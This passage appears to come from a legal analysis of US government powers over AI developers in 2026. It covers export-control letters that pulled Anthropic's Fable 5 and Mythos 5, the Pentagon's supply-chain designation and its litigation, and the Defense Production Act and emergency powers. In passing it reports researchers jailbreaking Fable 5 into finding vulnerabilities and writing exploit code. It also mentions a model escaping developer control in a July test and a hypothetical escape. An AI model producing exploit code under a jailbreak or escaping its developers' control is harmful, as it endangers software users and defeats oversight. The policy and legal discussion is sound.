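Federal prosecutors did bring a case involving OpenAI that same month, but the company was the alleged victim. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that prosecutors accused a former engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room to capture confidential discussions of the company's technology. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. Criminal law can deal with a person who secretly plants a device to steal information much more easily than with anything the models did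 in July.

Prosecutors could bring charges over the Hugging Face intrusion until July 2031, because the limitation period for most federal crimes is five years.

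## How did the government take two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026?

Three months before Trump's September post, his administration used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to them. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department did not have to prove a crime or ask a court's permission. Of the government's actions against AI companies up to September, this one best fits Trump's phrase about regulatory power, although its legal basis was weak in places.

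### The models and the letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a frontier model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) traces Executive Order 14409 to the alarm that followed. On 9 June, a week after Trump signed that order, Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the general public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking.

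The worry was that someone would jailbreak Fable, or get past its safeguards to reach the hacking ability underneath. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after it learned of Amazon's report. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive had taken the matter to the Treasury secretary.

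At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the letter required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply.

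Lutnick also said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not say what had led them to think so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, says the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible jailbreak.

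### The law Lutnick used

His authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence. BIS normally publishes a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose.

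In urgent cases BIS can bypass the list by writing privately to a company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new regulation. Commerce has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In April 2025, for example, one required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip there. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) concludes that the method was familiar but that nobody had used it this broadly.

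Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick cited. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on "emerging or foundational technologies" essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

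Neither fits the letter well. Section 4817 covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In the U.S. House of Representatives letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. That may be a good answer under section 744.22(b), but it does not explain how Commerce met the conditions of section 4817.

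Section 744.22(b) has a different problem because it concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order covered every foreigner. Commerce could reply that only a worldwide control would work, since a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose as, say, a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

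Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing. The order did not make Lutnick's letter unlawful, because an executive order cannot take away a power that Congress has granted.

### Why Americans lost access too

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in, say, California, the Export Control Reform Act counts this as an export to the country that person comes from. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Citizens, lawful permanent residents and some refugees do not count as foreign persons, but an Indian engineer on a work visa does. Lutnick's letter expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers.

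Americans using Fable 5 in the US, in Ohio for example, needed no licence, and Lutnick did not order Anthropic to cut them off. But the company had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for a cloud service with little more than an email address, and can disguise their location with a commercial virtual private network. Even perfect location data would not have shown that the engineer in San Francisco was a foreign national. Each foreign user Anthropic failed to exclude might have been a separate violation. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

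An export control does not have to end domestic access. This one did because it covered all foreigners and took effect immediately, and because Fable 5 was a mass-market product. With more time, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, or sold access only to firms that would vouch for their staff. American defence contractors already screen employees this way. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have helped Anthropic politically by making the order's harm obvious. That is possible, but the lack of time to screen users was reason enough for the shutdown.

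The order also had a large gap because, as the R Street Institute notes, nothing in it stopped an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting Anthropic's foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

### How the models came back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let the organisations named in an annex use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's terms, which also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The Next Web put the number of approved companies at more than 100. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Commerce knew who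 would be using it. Fable 5 stayed off the market. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

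The government attached conditions to withdrawing the licence requirement. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic says it will also give government testers early access to powerful new models and a significant amount of computing capacity.

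Export law does not obviously let Commerce order any of this directly, because the Act gives the department power over exports, not over early testing or the reporting of misuse by American customers. But because Commerce can halt sales with a letter, it can ask for a great deal in return for withdrawing that letter. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) on 3 August, five Democratic senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a developer to modify a model and raise the prospect of export controls if it does not. Kessler had been fairly open about the pressure in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409.

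### Is using a model remotely an export?

A frontier developer normally runs its model on its own servers or a cloud provider's. Users send prompts over the internet and receive replies, but they never get the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who had the weights and enough computing power could run a copy. Commerce could argue that the export is the weights, the content of the replies, or access to the running model. How many people a control can reach depends on which of these counts as the export.

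The weights are the easiest to bring under export law because a company can send them or hand them over, like a blueprint. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list for the first time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown and Reddie say only that the government does not enforce it. In any case, a control on weights would have applied to foreign employees who work with the weights and to copies that a company sends to data centres abroad. It would not have affected Fable's ordinary users.

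Rozenshtein also considers whether some of a model's replies are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and they already control some software and know-how for breaking into computers. If Fable 5 gave a user in Shanghai detailed instructions for building such a tool, Anthropic might well have exported technology. But most replies, such as a recipe or help with a spreadsheet, contain no controlled technology, and Lutnick's letter did not single out dangerous replies or name any controlled item that the models helped people to make. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use could be justified only as a precaution, if Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous replies. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters were too weak.

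Commerce therefore needed the widest theory, that access itself is an export. The department's own past positions count against that theory. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's source code or underlying technology. According to Mayer Brown, those opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had little need for the bill if Commerce already had that power, but a court would not treat an unfinished bill as proof of what the 2018 Act means.

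The deemed-export rule poses another difficulty because it applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access is not a release. Commerce might answer that Fable's users can extract more than they see. In distillation, a rival puts huge numbers of questions to a model and uses the answers to train its own, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay makes a good reply. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. If the chance of laborious reconstruction does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make every conversation with a chatbot one.

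Commerce relied on the legal theory with the weakest support to take Fable 5 off the market. Congress could settle whether that theory is valid by passing the remote access bill. Until then, Commerce can make the same claim again, and a company that receives a letter has to decide within hours whether to challenge the claim.

### Published models, free speech and private use

Export controls generally do not apply to software that its owner has published, which means making it available to the public without restricting further distribution. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this exception a "plausible out" for Anthropic, but it looks weak for Fable 5, because the public could use the model but not download it or pass it on. The exception is much more useful to developers of open-weight models, who let anyone download the weights. A licence requirement also has little practical effect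 after the weights are released, because copies are already all over the world. Commerce would have to act before publication, when it would face its most serious constitutional problem.

Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of rules that require official permission to speak. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption software, including by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, challenged the rules. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court in California held that source code can be expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor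 who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. But it did not decide whether the export rules were valid, and it said that courts must also weigh what code can do and the government's interest in national security.

EFF, a digital rights group that took part in the encryption fight, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns. The two rulings help Anthropic less than this suggests, because both concerned authors who wanted to publish code that other programmers could read. Anthropic keeps its code and weights secret, and nobody can read weights as an argument or an explanation. The model's users may have a better claim, because the Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), a case about Americans who wanted foreign political literature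 by post. A control on working attack code would probably survive such a challenge, but the government would have more trouble defending an order that also stops people from asking a model about history or medicine.

Export law may instead have too little reach when a company uses a model only internally. The 12 June letter covered foreign employees wherever they worked, and Mayer Brown warns that on a broad reading other developers might need licences for their own foreign staff. This could badly disrupt a laboratory, because the industry depends heavily on foreign researchers. But a developer could still train a model in the United States and let citizens and permanent residents run it, however dangerous it was. For example, a licence requirement would not have prevented OpenAI's July test if only Americans had worked on it. Export law controls who receives a technology but does not require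 safe design, and a model can escape its developer's control before anyone outside the company has used it.

### Penalties and the courts

Breaking export rules can cost a company far more than the ordinary federal fines. For each violation, Commerce can seek a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Commerce can also bar a company from exporting. The department does not need to prove intent. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that Commerce could impose civil penalties under an earlier export law on a company that had not known it was breaking the rules.

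A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Proving wilfulness is usually the hardest part of a case against an AI company, but an "is informed" letter makes it much easier. Lutnick addressed his letter to Amodei by name. If Anthropic had kept serving foreign users, its executives could not have claimed not to know about the requirement, although they could still have argued in good faith that remote access is not an export.

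Anthropic could have gone to court first, but Congress has sharply limited judges' power to review export decisions. A company harmed by a federal agency's action can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and argue that the agency was arbitrary, ignored the evidence or skipped a required step. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from that kind of review. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a Chinese-owned textile maker's challenge to its place on an export blacklist. The court held that the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that the company was unlikely to succeed. Companies can still bring constitutional claims, including a claim that officials punished them for their speech.

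The most natural objection to the June order is that it was arbitrary, but courts are least able to hear that objection. The argument that remote access is not an export has better prospects because it concerns the limits of the statute, but a judge might find those limits too unclear to conclude that the order plainly exceeded them.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. No ruling on their legality has been reported. The withdrawal probably left the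 judge with nothing to decide, unless Legion can show that Commerce is likely to impose similar controls again.

### Was the order justified?

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, made the fullest public case for the government's action. In a post that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, he wrote that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails failed, the public had Mythos. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. A senior official similarly told Fox Business that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

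*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026), written by an export lawyer, also sets out an argument for caution. If officials believe that foreigners may be obtaining a dangerous capability, they should stop the transfer first and settle the technical questions later. On this view, eighteen days without a chatbot is a minor loss if the alternative is a wave of attacks on hospitals and power grids. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

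But that argument depends on how much the jailbreak helped attackers. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the one vulnerability that Fable had shown how to exploit, and says all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 took a useful tool from defenders and did very little to hinder attackers. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in playing down the risk, but it named the models it compared, whereas Commerce kept its evaluation private. Kessler told Congress only that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments.

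Some people who took the danger seriously still thought the government had handled it badly. Dean Ball, who wrote the White House's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, told Politico that the concerns were "100 percent legitimate" but that officials were probably overreacting. Saif Khan, a Commerce adviser under Biden, called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based". The Cato Institute objected that nobody in the industry had expected the order, so companies would now have to guess which rule would be "creatively" enforced next. The five senators feared this uncertainty would drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension.

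The charge of retaliation is harder to assess. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) describes "bad blood" between Anthropic and the administration, which were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. But Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had made a specific technical repair, and officials also pressed OpenAI to limit a launch. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that accuses Trump of abusing his powers, accepts that the action may have been legitimate. The public evidence that the order was arbitrary is stronger than the evidence that it was revenge, because officials never published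 the standard that Fable 5 had failed.

The administration has not ruled out using export controls again. In October, a month after Trump's post, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told The Information that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He evidently saw export law as a way to discipline American developers as well as to keep technology from foreign armies, though he was not explaining what Trump had meant.

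## What can the president do under procurement, defence and emergency laws?

In March 2026 Emil Michael wrote the four-page memorandum behind the Pentagon's decision to use a different law to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. That designation lets federal agencies exclude a supplier from contracts on security grounds. It is a power over what the government buys, while two other laws reach further into private business. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets him, during a declared emergency, block dealings that involve foreigners.

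### The two supply-chain laws

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that foreign spies would tamper with military electronics. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 added a broader power, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Under either law, an agency can refuse to buy from a supplier and can bar its contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. Hegseth invoked both laws against Anthropic. He lost in one court and won in another, largely because the two laws differ.

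| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defence secretary and the heads of the military departments | The head of any executive agency |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Information technology that agencies use more generally |
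| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Judge struck down the designation on 27 August 2026 | Court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

A company has 60 days after notice to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law, according to Hickey's *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026). Anthropic filed both of its cases on 9 March.

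### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Hegseth held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations.

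On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that if the company did not help during the phase-out, he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency", with "major civil and criminal consequences". He cited no law, and he cited none when he made a very similar claim in September. About an hour after the order, Hegseth announced that nobody doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

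Among the reasons Michael gave in his memorandum were that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation, that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified that operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei had told it that Anthropic did not object to that use.

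In the California case, Lin provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most points in August. She held that the 2010 law covers covert acts such as hiding malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps required by Congress or the Pentagon's own rules. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment, which should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

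Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael's emails helped the company on this point. On 4 March, a day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract, which he was unlikely to have written if he suspected the company of sabotage. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute supported it. Lin blocked that ban and Trump's order to the agencies, but said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

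The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

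Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the September opinion in the Pentagon's favour. He read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had said it had no "kill switch" for models already in military systems. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military could not keep using old versions for ever. He also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company had argued for AI regulation.

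Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the words around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", suggested that Congress meant deliberate subversion. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings can both be right about the statutes, because they interpret different ones, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They are much harder to reconcile on free speech, because the judges disagreed about why the government had acted in the same dispute.

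Henderson's reading of the 2018 law seems better. Every developer shapes its model through training, so on Katsas's reading every developer could "manipulate" its product, and the definition would hardly distinguish a risky supplier from a safe one. In California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The text does give Katsas some support, since Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words indicated narrower concerns. The technology trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what might count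 as a risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, but the one under the 2010 law does not.

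### What a designation can and cannot change

A designation can cost a company a lot of money. Anthropic told Lin that the government's combined measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect. More than a hundred alarmed business customers had contacted the company.

But neither supply-chain law lets an agency order a company to fix a model, test it or stop training the next one. Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks after Hegseth signed the designation, and by then Lin had blocked only the purchasing measures. According to news reports cited in her order, the National Security Agency started using Mythos soon afterwards. The Pentagon also used the power to punish a supplier for keeping two safety restrictions, which gave rivals that wanted to keep their contracts a reason to drop similar ones.

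A president could use purchasing power to encourage safety instead. Agencies could, for example, require outside testing of the models they buy, though a developer that does not need federal contracts could refuse. But courts have been wary of contract terms that regulate a company's workforce or wider operations. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court held that President Joe Biden had probably exceeded his purchasing authority by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

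### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. Under Title I, the president can issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it before its other work. He can also "allocate" materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who may use them and for what. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. In March 2020, Trump invoked Title I to make General Motors prioritise federal orders for ventilators.

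Carrying out Hegseth's threat to Anthropic would have tested how far a priority order can change the terms of a sale. The Commerce Department's regulations generally let a supplier reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms, or if the order is for a product the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms, and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it did not sell. The government's best answer would have been that, as Lin found, the restrictions on military use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon could therefore have presented its order as a demand for software it already had, without the two restrictions. Its case would have been weaker if it had also needed Anthropic to retrain Claude to do tasks the model refused.

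No court had to decide, because Hegseth turned to the designation instead. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat to invoke the Act by the Friday of the deadline, and Lin's account of the dispute records no order under it. She treated the threat as evidence against the government, because using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security, yet days later Hegseth called the company a danger.

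The Act's power to gather information, in **Section 705**, is more useful for AI safety. It lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony where he needs them to administer the Act, or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Biden used this section in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe how they protected the training run and the resulting weights from theft, and to report the results of safety tests. Anyone who owned a very large computing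 cluster had to report it too. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never took effect. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Critics said that Biden had turned a law about wartime production into one about AI safety. His defenders could point to the law's wording on studying industry. The armed forces increasingly depend on AI, so the government can reasonably ask how capable these models are and whether a foreign state could steal them. That argument is fairly strong for reports on computing power and security, but weaker for a test of whether a chatbot deceives its users, for example. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this use of the law.

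Trump could order similar reports himself if section 705 is still in force. When Hegseth made his threat, most of the Act, including section 705 and the main powers in Title I, was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so using those powers in December depends on Congress having renewed them. The text of section 705 allows the president to use it for two years after the Act expires, but the expiry clause also covers that section, so a company could challenge a demand made after a lapse. Another part of the Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision.

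### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 underlies most American economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to the country's security, foreign policy or economy, and all or a substantial part of that threat must come from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

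The Act fits some AI problems well. A president could use it to bar American companies from dealing with a Chinese laboratory that had stolen a model's weights, or to stop a foreign customer from training a model on an American company's cloud servers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department relied on the Act to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with hacking. Commerce had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

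To protect the exchange of ideas, Congress also barred the president from using the Act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news, in any format. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also information, and perhaps that published model weights are too. The government could reply that a model is a tool, like software that runs a machine. The exception also does not cover some material that export law controls for reasons such as preventing the spread of weapons.

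The Supreme Court set a further limit on 20 February 2026, a week before Trump's order against Anthropic. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it ruled 6–3 that the Act does not allow the president to impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, but the majority concluded that this does not include taxing them. The ruling leaves the president's ability to block foreign transactions largely intact, because the Act expressly lets him "prevent or prohibit" them. But relying on a general word in the Act for a large new power is now risky.

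### Could any of these laws stop a training run?

Suppose an American company is training a frontier model at its own data centre in Texas. Officials fear the model will escape the company's control, and the president orders the company to stop.

The supply-chain laws do not authorise him to give the order. An agency could threaten to exclude the company unless it stopped training, and a company with large defence contracts might give in. If the company refused, the agency could only buy from other suppliers, and the training could continue.

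The president might try to use the Defense Production Act to take over the computers. An agency could order computing time from the data centre and give that order priority, which would displace the training run. This would work only if the government had a real defence use for the capacity. Even then, the company might move the run to another site.

Allocation offers a more direct route. Under Commerce's regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing an item or to stop using particular facilities. That is the closest wording in the three laws to a power to stop a training run. But allocation is meant for sharing out scarce supplies when priority orders cannot meet defence needs. The company's lawyers would surely argue that a president who stopped the run because the model was dangerous was using the power for a different purpose.

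There are two problems with using the emergency powers act here. First, a model that escapes from a laboratory in Texas is a domestic threat, although the government could argue that foreign spies might steal it. Second, the president would have to find a foreign interest in the property. His lawyers might point to foreign shareholders, since the Treasury Department, which administers most sanctions, reads "interest" broadly. But if a few foreign shareholders were enough, the president could use an emergency to control almost any large American company, and a judge would want strong evidence that Congress had intended that.

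Under the major questions doctrine, courts require an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), ruling that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a little-used part of the Clean Air Act to push the country's electricity generation away from coal. An order to halt frontier training would be similar, because it would affect an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars and would rest on an old law that no president had used that way.

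The government would have some good replies. An order to pause one training run for a month is much narrower than a plan for the whole electricity industry. The doctrine may also be weaker where national security is at stake, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a separate opinion in 2025. In the tariff case, only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. But that split doesn't help the government much, because an order to stop a training run looks doubtful on an ordinary reading too.

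If no statute supported the order, the president would have to rely on the Constitution alone, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills. Courts now rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the case over that seizure. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. At the time, the Defense Production Act included a power to take property, but Truman's lawyers called its procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. The Court would not let him avoid that procedure by invoking his role as commander in chief, even in wartime. Congress let the power to take property lapse in 1953, so a president today could not use it.

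In its California case, Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order all federal agencies to stop using its products. It won most of its other claims but lost this one, because Lin held that it had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's own constitutional authority. Her ruling would give little support to an order to stop the Texas run, because a president has a much stronger claim to direct what federal agencies use than what a private laboratory trains.

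Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would quickly block a compulsory AI permit system with no plausible basis in statute, and that even a Supreme Court majority aligned with Trump would not rush to approve one. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override.

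## Must companies let the government test a model before release?

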